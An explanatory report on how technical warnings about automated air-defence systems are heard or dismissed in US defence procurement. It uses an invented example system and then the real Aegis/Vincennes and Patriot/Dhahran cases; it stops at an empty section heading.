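# How engineers' warnings about automated weapons and decision aids are heard or dismissed in defence procurement

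## Who approves a military system, and where a warning can enter

Defence procurement is the process by which armed forces decide what equipment they need, pay companies to build it, test it and issue it to units. Since the 1980s, much of that equipment has contained software that takes over part of a human judgement. Some of this software controls weapons, and some serves as a decision aid, meaning software or a display that gives a person information or advice to act on. Engineers, testers and human-factors specialists, who study how people work with machines, have often warned that a system armed forces were using or about to use was unsafe or unproven. Some of these warnings led to repairs. Others reached only a supervisor, or reached an official who decided the risk was worth taking.

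A warning is a statement by technical staff, made before or during use, that a system has a specific fault, limit or unproven property that could cause harm. Whether it is heard depends a good deal on when it is raised and who holds authority at that time. Most of the public evidence is American, so this section uses an invented American example called Lantern, an air-defence computer that the US Army wants for its missile batteries. Lantern turns radar echoes into tracks, which are the computer's representations of moving objects. It also helps with identification, which means judging whether a track is friendly, neutral or hostile. In automatic mode, it fires at tracks labelled hostile unless a person stops it. Lantern has a fault. When two aircraft cross on the radar, it sometimes swaps their labels, so a friendly aircraft can be labelled hostile.

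### Requirement and contract

Lantern begins as a written requirement, in which officers and planners describe the threat and the performance they want. Since January 2026, requirements that concern several services have gone through a new Joint Force Requirements Process, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the Pentagon's buyers. Officials also review the mission and the first design concepts before the Pentagon commits to a purchase. *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020), a Department of Defense instruction that was still on the department's official list in September 2026, sets the rules for these reviews. A representative of the under secretary for research and engineering chairs the reviews for joint missions, and a service representative chairs the others. A human-factors specialist could warn the chair that the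 required firing time leaves a crew no chance to check a label. The officials responsible for the requirement then decide whether to relax it, which at this stage takes little more than rewriting a sentence.

Next, a programme office takes over as the government team that buys the system and answers for its cost, schedule and performance. Its programme manager drafts an acquisition strategy, and the official who approves each major step, called the milestone decision authority, signs it. The programme manager reports to a program executive officer, whose job under the Department of Defense's *Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2020) is to balance risk, cost, schedule and performance across a portfolio of programmes.

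The strategy determines which of six procurement pathways Lantern will follow, and therefore how many later chances there will be to object. The urgent pathway is meant to field equipment in less than two years, with reviews and documents "aggressively streamlined". On every pathway, the programme manager proposes which documents to produce beyond those required by statute. A tester who thinks the plan omits a necessary trial therefore needs to speak before anyone signs the strategy. In December 2025 GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that Pentagon test policy for the two pathways that account for most weapons spending largely lacked practices such as involving testers early. GAO recommended that the Pentagon require testers' input into acquisition strategies. The Pentagon agreed, but the recommendation was still open in March 2026.

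### Tests by the developer and by soldiers

The developer, the company that builds Lantern, now writes and tests the software. Developmental tests help engineers improve the design and check that it meets its technical specification. The agency responsible for developing the weapon normally runs or manages these tests, as GAO explained in *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985).

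Suppose one of the developer's engineers notices the swapped labels and tells a supervisor. The company decides whether to tell the programme office, and the programme manager decides whether to pay for a repair and whether anyone higher up needs to know. Both organisations lose by delay, and going around them can end the engineer's career, although some laws protect people who do it. *Engineering of Defense Systems* provides another route. Each service's top procurement official, the component acquisition executive, approves a team of independent reviewers and must keep the programme office from influencing who is on it. The team reports directly to that executive, and the programme manager has to correct the problems it finds to the executive's satisfaction. This helps the engineer only if the reviewers happen to ask about crossing tracks, or if somebody lets the engineer talk to them.

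Later, a separate agency within the service runs an operational test, in which ordinary military users try the system under conditions meant to resemble combat. Lantern could meet its entire specification and still fail this test, since a specification may never mention two aircraft crossing while a tired crew watches something else. The testers report their findings to the officials who decide on production. The Pentagon's test office (formally the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), which Congress created in 1983, also analyses the results of major programmes and reports on them to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. However, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the office as less able to carry out oversight after staff cuts in 2025.

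Under the U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, a major programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production, a small first batch, until it has completed its initial operational test, but the law does not require a good result.

Test results also have to arrive before the decision and reach the people who make it, and the early record on both points was poor. In its 1985 report, GAO examined five programmes in which production overlapped with development. All five began production without the operational test results most important for judging combat performance, and the Navy later had to make expensive repairs to F/A-18 aircraft it had already built. The Pentagon answered that cost and urgency had favoured proceeding and that it had limited the rate of production in almost every case. For *Weapon Performance* (1986), GAO drew on 63 reports from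 the previous 16 years. It counted 41 cases in which officials approved production before an operational test had started or finished, and 22 in which test reports lacked current, complete or accurate data. In one example, the ammunition trailer for the Army's Multiple Launch Rocket System tipped over when fully loaded and moving at normal speed, and the Army's test report did not adequately explain how much this mattered.

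### Release, use and updates

Release is the formal decision that a system may go to units. The US Army calls it materiel release and bases it on a finding that the system is safe, suitable and supportable. Safety staff, testers and maintenance specialists can all warn at this point. In July 2026 the Army moved release authority to the portfolio acquisition executives, new officials who answer for delivering all the systems in a portfolio, so they now receive those warnings and decide (McCallum, 2026, *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery*). Programmes now pick the requirements relevant to them from a library instead of starting from a long checklist and arguing for deletions. They also agree early with the safety and test communities on what evidence a release will need.

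That early agreement could help a warning, because a specialist can ask for a trial of crossing tracks before money and time run out. But the evidence for the new process is thin. The Army tried it in a six-month pilot involving 26 programmes, with a control group. McCallum, who leads the Army's work on materiel release, reports less paperwork and faster decisions, but does not say how many hazards either group found or missed.

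Once Lantern is with a battery, its crew and the developer's field staff see it work every day, and they can warn both the commander and the programme office. Within the hour, the commander can order the crew to switch out of automatic mode or to recheck labels by radio, but only the programme office can have the software changed.

A software update then sends Lantern back through part of the process and may reintroduce a fault that engineers had removed. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that a directive of 22 July 2026 from Army Secretary Dan Driscoll put all Army software development on a dedicated pathway. Under the directive, testing must "enable, not impede, rapid delivery", and test organisations must accept the vendor's own test data when feasible. Much of the evidence that an update to Lantern is free of a fault might therefore come from the developer that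 introduced it.

### Scoring a hazard and signing for it

Safety engineers turn a warning about a hazard into a score, and the score determines who may accept it. The method comes from MIL-STD-882, the US military standard on system safety. Its E edition, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), is still in force with a set of changes dated 27 September 2023, which GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), a catalogue entry, lists as the current version. Engineers judge how severe an accident could be, from negligible to catastrophic, the category that includes deaths. They then judge how probable it is over the system's life, from improbable to frequent. A briefing on the E edition at NDIA, the National Defense Industrial Association, shows how the two judgements combine:

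| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Unless engineers eliminate a hazard altogether, a named official must sign a risk acceptance, which is a decision to use the system although the known hazard remains. Under *Engineering of Defense Systems*, the component acquisition executive accepts high risks, an official at the level of program executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones. For high and serious risks, a representative of the future users must formally agree first. The U.S. Air Force is changing the title of its officials who accept serious risks. Under its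 *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), every program executive officer became a portfolio acquisition executive on 4 July 2026.

Lantern's swapped labels could lead to fratricide, an attack on one's own or allied forces by mistake. A crew could die, so the severity is catastrophic. If the engineers expect such an accident at some point in Lantern's life, the probability is occasional and the risk is high, and the service's top procurement official has to sign to accept it. Suppose the developer then adds an alert for crossing tracks, and the programme office argues that an accident is now possible but unlikely. An accident would still kill as many people, so the severity stays catastrophic, but the probability drops to remote and the risk to serious. The program executive officer can then sign instead. If the office can defend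 "improbable", the risk becomes medium, and the programme manager may accept it without the users' agreement.

An argument about probability is therefore also an argument about who decides, and test data may not settle it. If Lantern swapped labels once in every 1,000 crossings, a test with 200 crossings would have about an 82 per cent chance (0.999^200) of showing no swap. A clean test of this ordinary size is therefore consistent with both the engineer's fear and the manager's confidence. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one swap, the testers would need about 3,000 crossings.

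According to the same briefing, the Pentagon adopted the duty to sign before exposing anyone to a hazard only on 7 March 2007, so officials in the older cases worked without it. The standard is also under review. According to a 2024 presentation at NDIA, a working group listed 62 gaps in the E edition, and an F edition was to follow if the standard's overseers approved.

### Why the same warning sounds different to different people

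A programme manager who hears about the swapped labels thinks of the delivery date. The Department of War has made that date more important. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 gives portfolio executives power to move money and adjust a system's features to "deliver on time and under budget". One of these executives, Caroline Bean of the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), told companies in February 2026 to expect the use of prototypes to "get it out in the field and accept more risk", DISA reported.

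A commander under missile attack may want Lantern at once, even with its fault, because the old system misses missiles and people would also die during a delay. Testers are held responsible for the quality of evidence but not for delays, so they have an incentive to ask for one more trial. The developer's engineers usually know the software best, but their company depends on the contract and may fear that openly admitting a fault will help a competitor win the next one.

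None of this requires bad faith, but it makes it important who signs. The Army argues for giving portfolio executives authority over release on the grounds that one person should weigh safety, schedule and operational need together and answer for the result. But late delivery shows on that person's record immediately, while a rare fault may not show until a successor has the job.

### Warning, veto and the five fates of a warning

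American testers have mostly had the power to warn decision-makers, but not to block their decisions. In a draft of its 1986 report, GAO proposed that the services' test agencies should recommend whether a weapon was ready for production. The Pentagon refused and wanted the agencies to judge only whether the weapon was effective and suitable. GAO accepted this, reasoning that the final decision belonged to the Secretary of Defense. Similarly, the rules on independent technical risk assessments require service officials only to take the results "under advisement".

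Two provisions come closer to a veto. The law on low-rate production bars a major programme from moving to full-rate production until the operational test is complete, and the users' representative can block acceptance of a high or serious risk by withholding agreement. But that representative speaks for the forces waiting for the equipment and may be eager to get it.

A warning that cannot stop a decision can still have one of five outcomes. It is *never sent* if the engineer sees the swapped labels and tells nobody with responsibility for them. It is *not passed on* if a supervisor, a company or a programme office receives it and keeps it from the people who could decide, or files it without an answer. The rocket trailer case belongs here, at least partly, because the test report played down what the testers had seen. A warning is *disputed* when the recipient rejects the evidence or its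 importance and goes ahead for that reason, for instance by blaming the swaps on a faulty test radar. It is *accepted as a risk* when a named official acknowledges the hazard and signs for it. It is *acted on* when someone responds by changing the system, the way crews use it or the schedule, even if the change comes too late or does not work. One warning can have several of these outcomes in turn, as when a memo sits in a company's files for a year before it reaches an executive who orders a repair.

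### Two limits on the evidence

The public mostly learns of a warning when something has gone wrong and an inquiry, a lawsuit or an audit reveals it. If Lantern's engineer speaks up and the developer fixes the software the next week, nobody outside will hear of it. A mistaken warning that caused a needless six-month delay is almost as hard to find. Published cases can therefore show how warnings fail, but not how often. GAO's 41 cases of early production approval have the same limit, because they came from audits of testing problems and not from a random sample of programmes. For its review that year, GAO chose six systems partly because Congress had already taken an interest in them.

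Hindsight distorts the cases that do become public. After Lantern has shot down a friendly aircraft, investigators search for "swapped labels" and find a memo that seems to predict the accident. When it arrived, the memo may have been one of several hundred entries in a hazard log, many of them just as alarming and most of them about accidents that never happened. A reader would need to see those other entries to judge the manager who set the memo aside, and they rarely become public.

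## Aegis and the first years of independent testing, 1981 to 1988

In the early 1980s the US Navy was buying Aegis, a real air-defence system that divided the work between computers and crew much as the invented Lantern does. Aegis connects a powerful radar to computers that maintain the tracks and to launchers for anti-aircraft missiles. The Navy wanted it to protect aircraft carriers in the open ocean against a large Soviet attack. The first ship to carry it, the cruiser USS Ticonderoga, entered service in January 1983. On 3 July 1988 a later Aegis cruiser, USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board.

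### What Aegis left to people

Aegis could follow hundreds of tracks at once, work out where each was heading, share this information with other ships and guide missiles to targets the crew chose. It could not identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The military inquiry's report, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988), found that the radar operators on the Vincennes could not even judge an aircraft's size. The Los Angeles Times' *Beyond Visual Range*, printed four days after the shootdown, quoted a military expert who called identification the one part of Aegis that was not automatic.

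Crews relied heavily on "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment to identify aircraft. A ship sends a coded radio question, and a device on a friendly aircraft sends back the right code. A correct answer shows that the aircraft is friendly, but silence may come from an enemy, a neutral or a friend whose equipment has failed. Airliners carry a version that answers in Mode III, which military aircraft can also use. Mode II is reserved for military aircraft, and American intelligence had linked one Mode II code, 1100, to Iran's F-14 fighters.

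The Navy and the Air Force still used the Mark 12, an IFF system from the mid-1950s with vacuum tubes in some of its parts. After the shootdown, Thomas Fowler, an Air Force official who worked on identification, told the Los Angeles Times that the equipment sometimes failed when crews needed it. The Air Force had started work on a replacement in the 1970s, so the weakness was already known. Even earlier, during the Vietnam War, the Pentagon had ordered pilots to identify targets by eye after American fire brought down at least one American jet.

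### Testing the first cruisers

GAO had raised questions about the Aegis ships in earlier reports and returned to them a month after the first Aegis cruiser, the Ticonderoga, entered service. GAO's *Status of the CG-47 Cruiser and DDG-51 Destroyer Shipbuilding Programs* (1983) reported that the Navy still lacked a target that could test Aegis fully and was reviewing a proposal to modify an existing one. GAO asked the Secretary of Defense to watch the review closely and to approve the modified target if the proposal met the testing requirements.

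In January 1985 the Pentagon's inspector general reported that the department had complied with GAO's recommendation, and GAO closed it as "implemented". But complying required only a review and perhaps a decision to start development, so a modified target may still have been years from its first flight.

GAO also used the label "implemented" for a recommendation that the Pentagon had rejected. The auditors wanted the Navy to stop buying an additional radar, the SPS-49, for future cruisers. Congress withheld the money for two years, then funded the radar after the Pentagon asked it to reconsider. Counting "implemented" recommendations would therefore overestimate how often the auditors' warnings changed anything.

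Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican who had flown for the Air Force in Vietnam, often criticized Aegis in Congress. He argued that only a pilot who went to look could identify a target with certainty, and that forces firing at unseen aircraft would eventually kill their own people. Defenders of long-range weapons did not really deny this. Admiral Thomas Moorer, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the Los Angeles Times that such losses were certain in a European war, but thought simpler weapons would leave American forces worse off. An aircraft could launch an anti-ship missile before anyone on the ship could see it, so a captain who waited for visual identification might lose the ship.

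The Navy responded to doubts about Aegis partly with missile firings in April 1984, in which the system reportedly hit 10 of 11 targets. That score would be good evidence that the missiles could reach their targets but little evidence that a crew could identify them, because a crew on a firing range knows that an approaching drone is there to be shot down. Fogarty later recommended that some drones in live exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to others that simulated an attack.

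### A test office for Congress

Congress had wider doubts about how the services tested weapons. Its members worried that the tests were neither thorough nor realistic, and that Congress was voting on funding without complete and accurate results. They created the Pentagon's test office in 1983 to provide an independent check.

GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) says the law required the director to set testing policy, advise the Secretary of Defense and monitor all operational testing. Before a major programme went beyond low-rate production, the director had to tell Congress whether the testing had been adequate and whether it confirmed that the weapon was effective and suitable for combat. The law also required a separate annual report on all operational testing.

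The Pentagon set up the office in 1984, but it had no permanent director until April 1985. It was short of staff for its first few years and had grown to just over 40 people by 1988.

Bad test results could stop a programme in those years, as they did with the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun with its own radar, mounted on a tank chassis. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger cancelled it in August 1985, after about $1.8 billion of spending, because operational tests had persuaded him that it was not worth the further cost. He had the results while he could still refuse to buy more, and the Army did not yet depend on the gun.

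Aegis would have been much harder to stop. By July 1988 the Navy had 11 Aegis ships in commission and planned 16 more, and its carriers relied on them for protection. "If Aegis doesn't work, the carrier groups can't survive," a congressional aide told Time that summer.

### The audit of July 1988

Smith and three other members of the House asked GAO in June 1987 to examine the tests that the new office was overseeing. The auditors looked for major conventional weapons that had reached the decision on full production by the end of September 1987, while the office had a permanent director. They found ten and studied six. One was the Aegis air-defence system for the DDG-51, a new class of destroyer. The others were the non-nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile, the Army's Aquila drone and improved scout helicopter, and two Air Force systems, an infrared-guided Maverick missile and LANTIRN, a night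 navigation and targeting system.

The auditors asked the same set of questions about each weapon, from test planning to the final report to Congress. They based the questions on the Pentagon's own guidance so that nobody could accuse them of inventing a higher standard. To judge realism, for instance, they compared the enemy forces portrayed in the test with those in threat assessments the Pentagon had already approved.

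GAO found significant problems in the tests' planning, execution, realism, analysis and reporting. Limits of time, money and safety explained some of them, but many were avoidable. The tests tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat, and GAO concluded that the testing was inadequate for judging whether the weapons worked.

The test office's reports to Congress added further optimism. Every report the auditors checked contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and most contained both. Most of the office's favourable verdicts lacked evidence. The mistakes consistently made the weapon or its test look better. Carelessness alone would have produced some mistakes in the other direction, so the pattern suggests that an office created to check the services had adopted some of their optimism.

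The auditors then examined whether the office had influenced the six production decisions. In three, they found no sign of influence beyond its support for going ahead with production. In another, the office had no opportunity to affect the outcome. In the remaining two, its influence either could not be separated from that of other Pentagon offices or was "more apparent than real".

Much of the office's contact with the services was informal and undocumented, so GAO called its own findings about the office's influence inconclusive. GAO also had no comparable set of tests from before 1983 and could not say whether the office had improved matters. Its sample left out the Sergeant York, the programme that testing had most plainly stopped. The Sergeant York was one of the ten eligible programmes, but the auditors preferred recent systems with similar missions.

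GAO thought the law was adequate, so it recommended no change to it and asked for better management. Its auditors finished their fieldwork in March 1988, but GAO did not publish the report until 26 July, 23 days after the Vincennes fired.

### Seven minutes over the Gulf

The Vincennes left for the Gulf on 25 April 1988, five days after receiving its orders. Cox (2018), director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the Secretary of Defense approved the deployment over the objection of Admiral Carlisle Trost, the head of the Navy. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later defended the deployment, writing that Iran had Silkworm missiles that could reach a ship in the Strait of Hormuz within seconds and that an Aegis cruiser was the best defence against them. Because of the hurry, the crew missed two exercises that ships bound for the Gulf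 normally completed, although they trained in the Philippines on the way.

Eighteen commercial air routes covered at least half of the Gulf's navigable waters. On the morning of 3 July the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery were firing at Iranian gunboats when Iran Air 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian fighters. The Vincennes detected it on radar almost at once and destroyed it with missiles seven minutes later.

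Naval analysts recovered the ship's data tapes, and Fogarty compared them with what crew members remembered. The distances below are in nautical miles from the Vincennes.

| Distance | What the computers recorded | What at least one crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 34 miles | 6,160 feet, civilian code only | Military code 1100, taken to mean an F-14 |
| 25 to 20 miles | Climbing from 8,400 to about 10,000 feet | Descending |
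| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| About 12 miles | About 12,000 feet and climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet and descending, 445 knots |
| 10 miles, at launch | 12,950 feet | 6,000 to 7,000 feet |
| 8 miles, at impact | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

The military code probably came from an aircraft on the ground. The sailor in charge of identification selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but a separate device for reading IFF replies still covered the airport because its operator had to shift the covered area by hand. Atmospheric conditions that day were carrying radio signals much further than normal, so a reply from a parked military aircraft could have reached the ship. The sailor announced a possible F-14 over the internal voice network, and another crew member put that label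 on the large screens.

From then on the air-defence team mostly treated the track as an F-14, but one officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. Captain Will Rogers, who commanded the ship, raised a hand to show that he had heard.

The crew could find the aircraft's current altitude on a small readout at each operator's console, but the four large screens that commanders watched most could not show it. Those screens showed a flat map of the battle, with each track's course and speed and a label of up to 24 characters. The readout listed altitude as a number and gave no rate of climb, so to tell whether an aircraft was rising or falling, an operator had to remember one number and compare it with a later one.

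Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He kept his own screen on the gunboats and relied on spoken reports about aircraft. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, and a sharp turn to bring the other to bear threw books and loose equipment around the room. At the end, a junior sailor, the tactical information coordinator, reported that the aircraft was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed this on without looking at the readout in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry.

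Time reported that Crowe told the public soon afterwards that the aircraft had been descending at 7,500 feet. The tapes disproved this within weeks. Without them, the crew's mistaken account might have gone uncorrected, since many of the crew sincerely believed it.

### The view from USS Sides

The frigate USS Sides was about 18 miles away and exchanged track data with the Vincennes by radio link. Its captain, David Carlson, also heard that the aircraft was an F-14, but he looked at his console and decided it was no threat. In an account published by the U.S. Naval Institute, he recalled that the aircraft was slow, climbing and giving off no radar signals, and that he knew of no case in which an F-14 had attacked a ship. He was astonished to hear Rogers announce that he intended to fire, but he reasoned that the crew of an Aegis cruiser with an intelligence team aboard must know something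 he did not.

Some of Carlson's sailors had recognised the civilian code. They remembered telling the tactical action officer that the aircraft was a pilgrim flight, but the officer did not remember hearing it. Even on this calmer ship, the captain learned of the identification only after the missiles had left. Carlson was an experienced officer and had read the track correctly, but the reputation of Aegis helped to keep him silent. He later took part of the blame for not pressing Rogers to reconsider.

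Gene Rochlin, who studied large technical organisations at Berkeley, drew a stronger conclusion from the comparison in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990). He wrote that a low-technology ship had recognised an airliner in precisely the circumstances in which a high-technology one had failed. This goes too far, because Carlson had judged the aircraft to be a harmless F-14, not an airliner. The circumstances also differed, since the aircraft was heading for the Vincennes but would pass the Sides at a distance, and the Sides was not in a gun battle.

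Carlson also thought that the crew of the Vincennes had been looking for a fight. In a 1989 account excerpted in the RISKS Digest (1989), an online forum on computer hazards, he guessed that they felt a need to prove that Aegis was viable. If he was right, years of criticism had made the crew more eager to use the system. Rogers, however, described his own conduct in the Gulf as cautious.

### Stress, display or organisation

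Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. Two Navy medical specialists had suggested the idea of "scenario fulfilment". Once the tactical information coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking, he may have read his display as though it showed what an attacking F-14 would do.

The inquiry also suggested, more simply, that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which was falling, and that others may have taken it for altitude. A call of "eleven", "ten", "nine" could mean miles or thousands of feet. He might also have confused distance and altitude on his own readout. One of the wrong altitudes, 7,800 feet, may be a true reading that people remembered as coming from the wrong moment, because the wreckage fell through that height 33 seconds after the missile hit.

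Someone on the Vincennes may also have used the airliner's old track number and read another aircraft's data. The ship first followed the airliner as track 4474 and then adopted the number 4131, which the Sides was using. Soon afterwards 4474 referred to another aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, and one operator on the Vincennes called up that track for five seconds. The crew later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots. Fogarty established that no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 and ruled out a mix-up over the data link, but these findings do not exclude use of the old number. The tapes cannot show whether this happened, because they did not preserve what Rogers and his air-defence adviser did at their consoles.

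Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, whose command had ordered the inquiry, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. He issued a letter of censure to the air-defence adviser for failing to check it. Crowe doubted that any single item would have changed the decision in the time available, and the Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn on Crowe's recommendation. The inquiry found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy.

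Fogarty also found that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. In later Patriot accidents, by contrast, crews trusted computers that were wrong. Aegis had design problems of its own, however. Its large screens could not show altitude, and its IFF reader stayed on the airport while the airliner flew away. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider both. Crowe went further and asked for "some additional human engineering" on the displays, including an indicator showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. These recommendations suggest that the crew's errors were not the only problem.

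Rochlin objected to the inquiry's focus on whether Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had. Investigators had concentrated on this because Navy tradition holds the captain responsible for everything aboard. Rochlin wanted to know how the information had become so wrong. He rejected stress as an excuse, reasonably, since a warship's crew will be under stress whenever its weapons matter. He also pointed out that the officer formally coordinating air defence was new to the post and that his colleagues thought him weak, so the excited tactical information coordinator became the leader in practice. Fogarty had recorded much of this, but treated it as a matter for the ship to put right.

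In October 1988, five psychologists chosen through the American Psychological Association testified before the House Armed Services Committee. According to Rochlin, they said that "operator error" was no longer enough to explain failures in such complex systems, and they criticised federal agencies for supporting too little research on decisions under stress. One described a "glass cockpit" syndrome, in which people must operate highly sophisticated systems under great pressure. Rochlin saw little sign that the committee or the Navy wanted to pursue these concerns.

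The altitude was on the adviser's console and he did not look, so the display alone cannot account for the error. But if the large screens had shown the altitude, commanders would have had a chance to notice that the spoken reports were wrong. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the public version of the inquiry did not mention that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters before opening fire on the gunboats. It also left out that the ship's data showed the boats turning towards it only after Rogers had received permission to shoot.

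### What people had said beforehand

The best-documented concern from before July 1988 was identification, and an incident in the Gulf renewed it on 8 June, when the frigate USS Halyburton challenged a British Airways flight that was landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. Air traffic controllers protested formally, and an American embassy apologised. Fogarty called this the first documented conflict between civilian aircraft and the American task force. On 28 June the task force sent its ships airline flight information for the first time, including the schedule of Iran Air 655. The Vincennes had this information in its control room on 3 July, and the sailor in charge of identification checked it when the track appeared, but the flight was late.

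That response dealt with schedules and did not change the radio challenges. Ships still addressed an "unidentified aircraft" by its course and speed, and a pilot might not realise that the message was for him. Fogarty recommended only after the shootdown that ships also read out the aircraft's IFF code and its position relative to a geographical point.

No known document records an engineer or tester objecting before July 1988 that the large Aegis screens could not show altitude, and the inquiry mentions no such warning. Matt Jaffe, who had worked on the design of the Aegis interface, commented on the accident in May 1989. Some of his comments survive in a reply by Steve Philipson in the RISKS Digest. Jaffe suggested, among other things, that Aegis had continued to display an old military code after the airliner took off. Philipson, who had read the official report, answered that the civilian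 replies had appeared clearly with the current altitude, though he agreed that a less ambiguous display would make such errors less likely. He mentions no earlier warning by Jaffe. Perhaps nobody foresaw the problem, or perhaps someone raised it within the Navy or the company and it was never reported outside.

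## The Patriot clock error at Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks near Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 American soldiers and wounding almost 100. The Patriot missile battery guarding the area never fired, because a fault made its computer look for the Scud in the wrong place. The US Army had been warned of the fault and had had measurements of it for two weeks. Army engineers had already accepted that the error was real and written a correction, which reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

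Patriot is a mobile air-defence system that Raytheon makes for the US Army. Each battery has a radar, a control station and usually eight launchers. Its designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft over Europe, with each battery running for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, batteries mostly stayed at fixed sites to defend airfields, ports and cities against missiles that flew more than twice as fast as those aircraft. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the main public inquiry into the failure, traced it to how the computer handled time.

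### From a tenth of a second to 687 metres

When the radar detects a possible Scud, the computer predicts where the missile will be when the radar next looks for it. It then processes only the echoes from that area, known as the range gate. An echo inside the gate confirms the target. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer finds nothing and does not track the missile.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the computer started, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., never end. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, and Skeel showed in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* that the software kept 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The stored value was therefore 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), or about 0.0999999046,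 which made every tick about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

The clock error is therefore 2⁻²⁰, or about one millionth, of the running time. The gate moves by that error multiplied by the target's speed. After 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, the error is 0.3433 seconds, and a Scud flying at 2,000 metres per second covers 687 metres in that time.

| Running time | Ticks counted | Clock error | Shift of the range gate | Shift as a share of the gate |
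|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 288,000 | 0.0275 seconds | 55 metres | 20% |
| 20 hours | 720,000 | 0.0687 seconds | 137 metres | 50% |
| 100 hours | 3,600,000 | 0.3433 seconds | 687 metres | 250% |

GAO's distances do not quite fit the speed it gave for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which would make the last shift about 575 metres. They fit better with the 6,500 to 7,200 feet per second that *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis 1992), testimony for GAO, gave for Iraq's modified Scud. At either speed, the gate was far from the missile.

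Skeel noticed that this arithmetic did not fully explain the failure. A prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses. If both times are wrong by the same one part in a million, so is the interval, and over one second the missile would be misplaced by about two millimetres. The error became dangerous because programmers changing the software for the Gulf had added a more accurate way of converting the clock's count, but had not inserted it in all of the half-dozen or so places that needed it. The computer then subtracted a shortened time from an accurate one, so the interval included the whole error since start-up.

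### Fifteen days in February

Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders did not use the available portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and on 11 February the Patriot programme office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 per cent after eight hours of continuous running.

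Officials at the programme office thought this was unusual and assumed that other users did not run their systems for eight hours at a time. Even so, they confirmed the loss of accuracy and changed the software. They released the corrected version on 16 February, five days after the data arrived.

On 21 February the office sent Patriot users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and announcing that a software change was coming. The message did not specify how many hours counted as very long. Officials later told GAO that they had seen no need for more detail because they presumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target.

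The Associated Press obtained internal Army reports that summer and gave a somewhat different account. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) reported that technicians considered the problem minor and sent crews no alert bulletins. An internal memo of 20 February listed the correction among several software improvements, but later memos mentioned neither the tracking problem nor any need to shut the computer down periodically. GAO spent seven months on its review and interviewed the programme office's staff, so there probably was a message, though perhaps it did not read like an alert. Neither account establishes whether anyone in Alpha Battery, the unit defending Dhahran's air base, saw it.

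The corrected software had to be delivered on tape, and Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging transport in wartime. But according to *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Sağlam, 2016), a student paper based on press reports from 1991, the tapes left the United States on 23 February and reached Riyadh on the 24th, having been sent without the highest delivery priority. If those dates are right, seven of the ten days between the software's release and its arrival in Dhahran passed before the tapes left the country.

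By the evening of 25 February, Alpha Battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Major Larry Hollars, its battalion commander, watched on a monitor in his bunker as the Scud came within about 20 miles of the air base. He could see that Alpha's radar was not tracking it. A few minutes later, an Air Force fighter wing called to tell him there were casualties.

Army investigators considered the clock error the most likely cause but said nobody would ever know for certain. GAO had checked the relevant machine instructions itself and was more confident.

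### What the crews needed to know

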